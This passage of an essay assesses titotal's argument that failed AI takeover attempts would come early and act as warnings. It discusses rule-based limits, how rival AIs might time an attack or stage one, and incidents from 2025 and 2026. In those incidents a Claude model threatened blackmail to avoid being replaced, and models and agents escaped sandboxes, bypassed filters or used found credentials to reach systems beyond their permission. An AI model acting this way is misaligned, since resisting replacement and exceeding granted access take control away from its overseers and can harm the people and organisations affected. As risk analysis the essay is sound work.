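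Titotal allows several exceptions. A sudden jump from being able to kill one person to being able to conquer the world would carry an AI over the valley, though titotal considers this very unlikely. The more plausible exceptions involve people who reward bad behaviour. A dictator might train a military AI against gangsters, then rebels, then whole countries, until it is used to killing millions. A company might ignore its AI's crimes while its share price is rising, and find out too late that the AI has enough blackmail material to protect itself. Someone worried about AI risk might deliberately build a fanatical AI with the fixed goal of preventing unsafe AI within the law. In titotal's story, this AI manipulates the US Supreme Court into making murder legal on 29 February, then kills everyone that day. These exceptions are large because armies and companies are among the most likely builders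 of powerful AI.

### Can rules restrain an AI that wants too much?

Titotal (2022), in *Chaining the evil genie*, had already argued that rules could restrain even a fanatical AGI. Introductions to AI risk often describe a game in which someone proposes a harmless goal for an AI, someone else finds a loophole that lets it kill everyone, and each new rule leads to a new loophole. Titotal replies that the later loopholes may be much harder to exploit, just as a trained runner might finish a marathon but not in under two hours with broken legs. On this view, developers need only enough rules to put takeover beyond an early AGI's abilities, or to make it more trouble than it is worth.

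One such rule is a bounded goal. An AI that wants exactly one paperclip, and has a paperclip factory, gains nothing by conquering the world. A time limit also helps, since an AI that cares only about the next month can't spend twenty years secretly gathering strength. Titotal would also deny the AI any reward once its actions had caused a human death, with no credit for saving other lives. The AI might then try to subdue people without killing them, for instance by putting their brains in jars, but it could hardly do this to billions of people without a fatal mistake. Titotal combines these rules in an instruction to produce at most a million paperclips within a year, for under $10,000, without causing any deaths or shortening the lives of any group by more than ten years.

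If each rule independently halved the chance of a takeover, ten rules would cut it by a factor of about a thousand. But an EA Forum reader named Lumpyproletariat pointed out that rules can fail together, since a method that breaches a wall of red bricks will probably breach a wall of blue ones. Titotal answered that some limits would defeat almost any method, such as having to conquer medieval France in one second.

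Another reader, Mauricio, objected that such strict limits would also stop an AI from doing large, long-term projects. Titotal replied that even loose limits would help a great deal. A cap of a trillion paperclips would barely restrict a manufacturer, but titotal estimates it would reduce what the AI could gain from a takeover by about 50 orders of magnitude. A cap works best if the AI can reach it honestly. If it can't, or if it wants to be as certain as possible of reaching it, even a small gain might be worth a takeover. Titotal therefore suggests asking the AI for a good enough chance of success instead of the highest possible one.

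The main objection, as titotal accepts, is that writing a rule does not put it into an AI's values. Titotal had addressed "outer alignment", choosing a safe goal, but not "inner alignment", getting the AI to adopt it. For example, an AI with a time limit might learn to tamper with the clock. The bullseye essay's partial answer is that an AI might pick up some limits anyway. Nobody would keep an AI that spent ten thousand years designing a perfect door, and if developers delete every AI that tries to kill people, the survivors may come to treat killing as forbidden. The door argument is sound, but that pressure would only make AIs hurry. The killing argument again relies on selection, so Cotra's worry applies to it too.

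Language models have made it easier to tell an AI what people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this if it were superintelligent, and it said no, explaining that the aim was to save lives. This is good evidence that the model understood the request, but much weaker evidence of how an AI would act if it had a real task and could finish it sooner by doing harm.

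### How AIs behaved in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Anthropic ran a test much like titotal's upgrade problem. It placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where emails revealed that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead, which Charlie would not have done. Of the cases described here, this one comes closest to a hostile motive, because the model acted against a person to avoid being replaced. But Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and trying to avoid replacement is very different from wanting to rule the world.

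More serious cases involved real computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. A model that attacks a real system it believes is simulated is not showing hostility to anyone. This explanation is less convincing for a fifth incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

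Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither fault is a desire for power, but the willingness to do harm is a mild form of what the argument for doom requires, an AI that finds it acceptable to harm other people in order to finish its job. In the *System Card* (2026) for its next models, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

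Later results fit titotal's account of selection better. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment for running programs safely. In a sandbox Anthropic had deliberately weakened, it used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. It was also a stronger model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that it formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. So within about five months, a serious fault became much rarer while the models grew more capable. But good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence when models can recognise that they are being tested.

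None of these incidents shows that an AI wanted to take over. Better evidence would be an AI that kept gathering access or money after finishing its task, or that sought control over people when that control wouldn't help with its task.

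## Would failed takeover attempts come first, and would they make later AI safer?

If an AI wanted to control the world, its obvious strategy would be to behave well until it was strong enough to win. Titotal thinks that some AIs would have to act sooner and that others would misjudge when they were ready. The first attacks would then probably fail, and people would learn from them. Much of the essay's optimism depends on this, because an AI's mental flaws and hard scientific problems may only delay a takeover, whereas failed attacks might prevent one.

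### Why a hostile AI might not wait

In one of the posts behind the essay, titotal argued that companies would keep releasing new AIs, whereas stories of slow takeover usually feature a single AI with unlimited time to prepare. If the AIs were all fanatical maximisers, they would be enemies of one another as well as of humanity, because one can't fill the universe with paperclips while another fills it with pencils. Even an AI's next version would be its enemy if developers had changed the goal.

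Titotal modelled the dilemma by assuming that an AI must first defeat humanity and then defeat its rivals. If all the AIs are equally strong, its chance of final success is:

P(success) = P(defeating humanity) ÷ number of AIs

Suppose an AI starts out alone, with a 1% chance of defeating humanity, and this chance doubles every year. If the number of AIs grows by half each year, it does better to wait. After six years it has a 64% chance against humanity and shares the world with about ten others, so its overall chance of winning is nearly 6%. But if the number of AIs triples each year, its overall chance falls by a third annually, so it should attack at once, even if its initial chance is only one in 100,000. A weak AI may therefore attack early even when it has judged its chances correctly.

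The argument applies best to the fanatical AIs that titotal doesn't expect developers to build. An AI with modest goals would have less reason to hurry, and if it came to want power only once it could win, it would give no warning.

Rival AIs might also cooperate. One reader suggested that an AI wanting red paperclips and one wanting blue ones could agree to divide the universe according to their strength. Another doubted they could trust each other to keep the agreement, though a third thought AIs might be able to prove their intentions in ways people can't. Titotal expects alliances to collapse because each member plans to destroy the others, and any of them could win people's trust by exposing the plot. But titotal thinks a stable alliance would probably be the worst case for humanity.

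Titotal's post also raises the possibility that an AI might arrange for a rival to launch a limited attack, killing hundreds or thousands of people, in the hope that governments or the public would restrict new AIs but keep existing ones that seemed safe. People would be responding to a real warning, but their response would protect the AI that had arranged the attack.

### How early would the first attack come?

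A later post, titotal's *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024), relies on error instead of rivalry. It is named after a player in a *World of Warcraft* video who charges at monsters while his team is still planning, and gets everyone killed. Titotal imagines a thousand hostile AIs secretly preparing to attack. Each needs ten years of preparation for an 80% chance of victory, but has to estimate the time needed for itself. The estimates follow a bell curve with an average of ten years and a standard deviation of two years.

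Most of these AIs are roughly right and would probably win if they got the chance. But the most overconfident one attacks first, typically after about 3.8 years. With ten AIs, the first attack typically comes after about 7.5 years. Each AI has an even chance of guessing at least ten years, so the chance that none attacks too early is about one in a thousand with ten AIs and one in eight with three.

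Titotal treats the AIs' errors as independent, which is doubtful if many of them are copies of a few models. The following extension is not titotal's. If any two estimates have a correlation of r, the expected time of the first attack among a thousand AIs is about:

10 − 2 × 3.24 × √(1 − r) years

The 2 is the standard deviation, and 3.24 is how many standard deviations the lowest of a thousand independent estimates falls below the average. An error that all the AIs share moves every estimate in the same direction, so only the remaining differences make one AI attack before the others. The table also shows the chance that an attack at the expected time succeeds, assuming this chance doubles each year, as in the earlier example, and reaches 80% in year ten.

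| Correlation between estimates | Expected first attack | Chance that it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 years | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 years | 3% |
| 0.9 | 8.0 years | 19% |

The first attack has almost no chance of succeeding if the AIs' errors are independent. If the AIs are closely related, it still comes early on average, but it has almost a one-in-five chance of ending in conquest, and about one time in seven it doesn't come early. Counting every running copy as a separate plotter therefore makes titotal's result look safer than it is. Copies do have one advantage for humanity, which is that catching one plotting would be a good reason to suspect the rest.

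Titotal also simulated releasing the AIs over five years. The preparation they needed fell from ten years to one as they improved, and the standard deviation of their estimates fell from three years to one. In 10,000 simulations, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, before the better AIs had arrived, and was 7.6 years premature.

An AI did win in a simulation where titotal spread the releases over 50 years and had the required preparation fall from 100 years for the first AI to one year for the last. The standard deviation of the AIs' estimates of this time fell from ten years to a tenth of a year. The last AI is ready around year 51, and an AI from the first year would attack before then only if it underestimated the time it needed by about five standard deviations. When titotal reduced the initial requirement to 70 years, an underestimate of about two standard deviations was enough,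 and the first attack was premature again. Failed attacks therefore come first only if the early AIs' errors are large compared with the speed of progress. Titotal thinks they will be, but accepts that the argument fails if AI goes from harmless to unbeatable almost overnight.

A cautious AI might wait until it was almost certain of victory. Titotal replies that only some AIs have to be reckless, and that an AI that waits risks being discovered or replaced. RobertM, commenting on *The bullseye framework*, doubted that many AIs would be smart enough to have goals and plan for them but too foolish to see that they would lose. RobertM added that AIs built on language models might be especially hard to catch at that level of ability, since their training data includes stories in which such plots fail.

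Titotal's best answer is that an AI could be very good at mathematics but very bad at judging how governments would react. Predicting the outcome of a war with humanity is also much harder than knowing that such wars occur in fiction. So the range of ability in which an AI would attempt a takeover and fail may be wider than RobertM thinks. Whether any AI falls into that range before a competent one arrives depends on how varied the AIs are. If a few companies train most of them in similar ways, they may all learn to wait.

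### Would the next AI be safer?

In the bullseye essay's scenario, once AIs can conceive of taking over the world, each has only a one-in-a-million chance of being friendly and a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to conquer the world. Nearly all of them are hostile and weak. Many wait, but some rebel and fail, and people who investigate the others find more plots. Governments ban at least the design responsible, and perhaps all AI, and companies spend far more on safety because they can't sell AI without it.

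With the next design, the chance that an AI is friendly rises to one in a thousand. After another round of rebellions and research, it reaches one in two. People can then use safe AIs to design more safe AIs and to stop hostile ones, and the danger almost disappears. In all three rounds, the chance that an AI can conquer the world stays at one in a billion, because titotal assumes that closer monitoring cancels out the extra computing power.

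That constant figure does nearly all the work. Suppose companies build a million AIs in each round, with independent chances of being both hostile and able to win:

| Round | Chance each AI is friendly | Risk if the odds of being able to conquer stay at one in a billion | Risk if those odds rise tenfold each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one in a million | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | one in a thousand | 0.1% | 1% |
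| 3 | one in two | 0.05% | 5% |

Friendliness becomes 500,000 times as likely over the three rounds, but this only halves the risk, because the share of hostile AIs falls from nearly all to half. If the chance of an AI being able to conquer the world rose tenfold each round, the third round would be about fifty times as dangerous as the first. The story ends well if monitoring keeps pace with capability until safety research succeeds, but people who fear doom dispute that this will happen.

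An EA Forum commenter made the objection more simply: if one AI doesn't destroy the world, people will build a more capable one, so the first AGI's failure to kill everyone wouldn't rule out doom. Titotal replied that early events affect the outcome. If a rogue AI had killed ten million people before anyone stopped it, governments would regulate AI, companies would fund more safety research, and everyone would watch for the same tactics. Later AIs would be stronger, but they would face a harder task. If every new rogue AI met a thousand safe AIs of equal strength, making them all stronger would not help the rogue.

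This answers the claim that failed attacks can't matter, but doesn't show that they will matter enough. For that, the thousand guardians must actually be safe, and attacking must not be much easier than defending. A thousand guardians may not help much against an engineered disease that spreads in days if they need months to develop a vaccine.

Vladimir Nesov, who otherwise doubted titotal's case, suggested a better reason for hope. If progress is slow enough for warning shots, a failed attack would provide useful evidence as well as alarm, and researchers could correct their safety methods on AIs about as clever as people. Those methods might keep working on stronger AIs, whereas methods developed on much weaker AIs might not.

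Seth Herd accepted that progress would be slower and warning shots were likely, but thought titotal had weakened only minor parts of the case for doom. Herd argued that in the long run, something smarter than people and indifferent to them would get its way, as our species did when the other human species died out. Titotal, who had mainly been arguing against the claim that doom is imminent and certain, replied that the smarter side doesn't always win a short fight, since a gorilla would beat Einstein in a cage. Titotal added that the Neanderthals might have survived if they had controlled the whole planet, known that modern humans would eventually outcompete them, and been able to wipe them out easily.

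The Neanderthal comparison supports titotal's argument only while people remain willing to use their advantage. Companies and armies have strong reasons to give AIs more control, and if they do so gradually, people might never reach a point where destroying the AIs seemed necessary. Titotal doubts that people will give up control soon, and doubts that an indifferent superintelligence would bother to kill isolated groups such as the inhabitants of North Sentinel Island. The second doubt may be a good reason to think humanity would avoid extinction, but a superintelligence could still kill everyone else.

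### Would people heed the warning?

Titotal expects a strong public reaction even to a small AI disaster. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed air travel for decades, and Chernobyl held back nuclear power despite a fairly low death toll. On this view, AI could provoke such a reaction without being hostile. A military drone that bombed a paintball club by mistake, or a person who used AI to seize a small country, might frighten people as much as an AI rebellion would. Titotal admits that such a seizure could start an arms race instead.

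Yudkowsky and Soares are much less hopeful in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book. They argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy first attempt, so any warning would have to come from a weaker AI, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, companies might say the AI needed to be smarter.

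Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies could learn much from a failure. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers could identify the probable causes because they understood every part of the spacecraft. AI developers can retrain a model until it misbehaves less often, but they can't trace the behaviour to its cause in the same way. This is a good objection to the idea that failures will quickly lead to reliable safety, but a weaker one to titotal's hope that they will lead to better monitoring, because people can detect and block misbehaviour without understanding its cause.

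COVID-19 is Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of a wasted warning. The mere possibility that the virus came from a laboratory seemed reason enough to stop experiments that make viruses more dangerous, yet by August 2025 this research continued in most of the world with few restrictions. By contrast, people soon agreed about who or what was responsible for September 11 and Chernobyl. But agreement about the cause doesn't guarantee a sensible response. The United States responded to September 11 partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks but which some officials already wanted to remove. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence, if politicians had one ready.

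A 2026 analysis on LessWrong examined which disasters might produce an effective response. An event would have to come in time, shock people, and lead them to blame AI and conclude that AI development should slow down. A pandemic made with AI's help might not produce that response, because nobody could prove AI's part in it and people would want AI to help find a cure. A cyberattack that cut off fuel or water would get attention, as the 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline did in the south-eastern United States, but the natural response would be to buy more AI for defence.

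The analysis concluded that there might never be a warning shot that prompts an adequate response. But it dealt mainly with military uses of AI and with people who misuse it, and left autonomous rogue AI for later work, so it weakens titotal's claim about rebellions less than the claim that accidents and misuse would serve as warnings. If an AI attacked people for its own purposes, companies could hardly blame a terrorist. Even then, a country that feared its rivals might race to build a stronger AI, much as the United States spent heavily on science after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

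### The warnings of 2026

By late 2026 there had been several alarming incidents but no known attempt to take over the world. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an OpenAI agent was practising searches on September 20 using a stored copy of the web. It was not supposed to have live internet access, but it found a gap in the filter that controlled which sites it could reach, and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools.

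Other incidents had come to light by then. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI agents had found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education, though the data was already public. Agents had also reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online without being told to. The pause in training was OpenAI's second halt in three months. The first followed a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI start-up, which raised fears that the industry was losing control.

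A warning shot in titotal's sense is a failed attack. The agent that reached a chatbot doesn't qualify because it was not attacking anyone, and neither do the agents that collected and reposted public data. The Hugging Face incident comes closer because it was an attack, but hacking one company is much less than trying to defeat humanity. None of these incidents was a deadly accident of the kind titotal also expects to cause alarm. They resemble the beginning of a story in titotal's 2024 post, in which AIs escape onto the internet and people dismiss them as bad malware, although OpenAI, at least, did not dismiss its agent.

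The response gives titotal some support, since a company stopped its most valuable work though no one had died. The pause ended on October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training now has no live internet access and that a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is a small example of titotal's mechanism, in which a failure makes the next escape harder. But OpenAI went back to training stronger models after less than two weeks.

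Anthropic's delay is weaker evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this, so the delay was not a reaction to a warning shot. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

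Governments have done less than titotal's story requires. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, but Congress had not passed it by early December. President Trump agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but Condon reported that Trump then ruled out "putting on brakes" because the United States was ahead of China. A deliberate killing by an AI might push governments to do more, but after the incidents so far, companies can still decide how long to pause.
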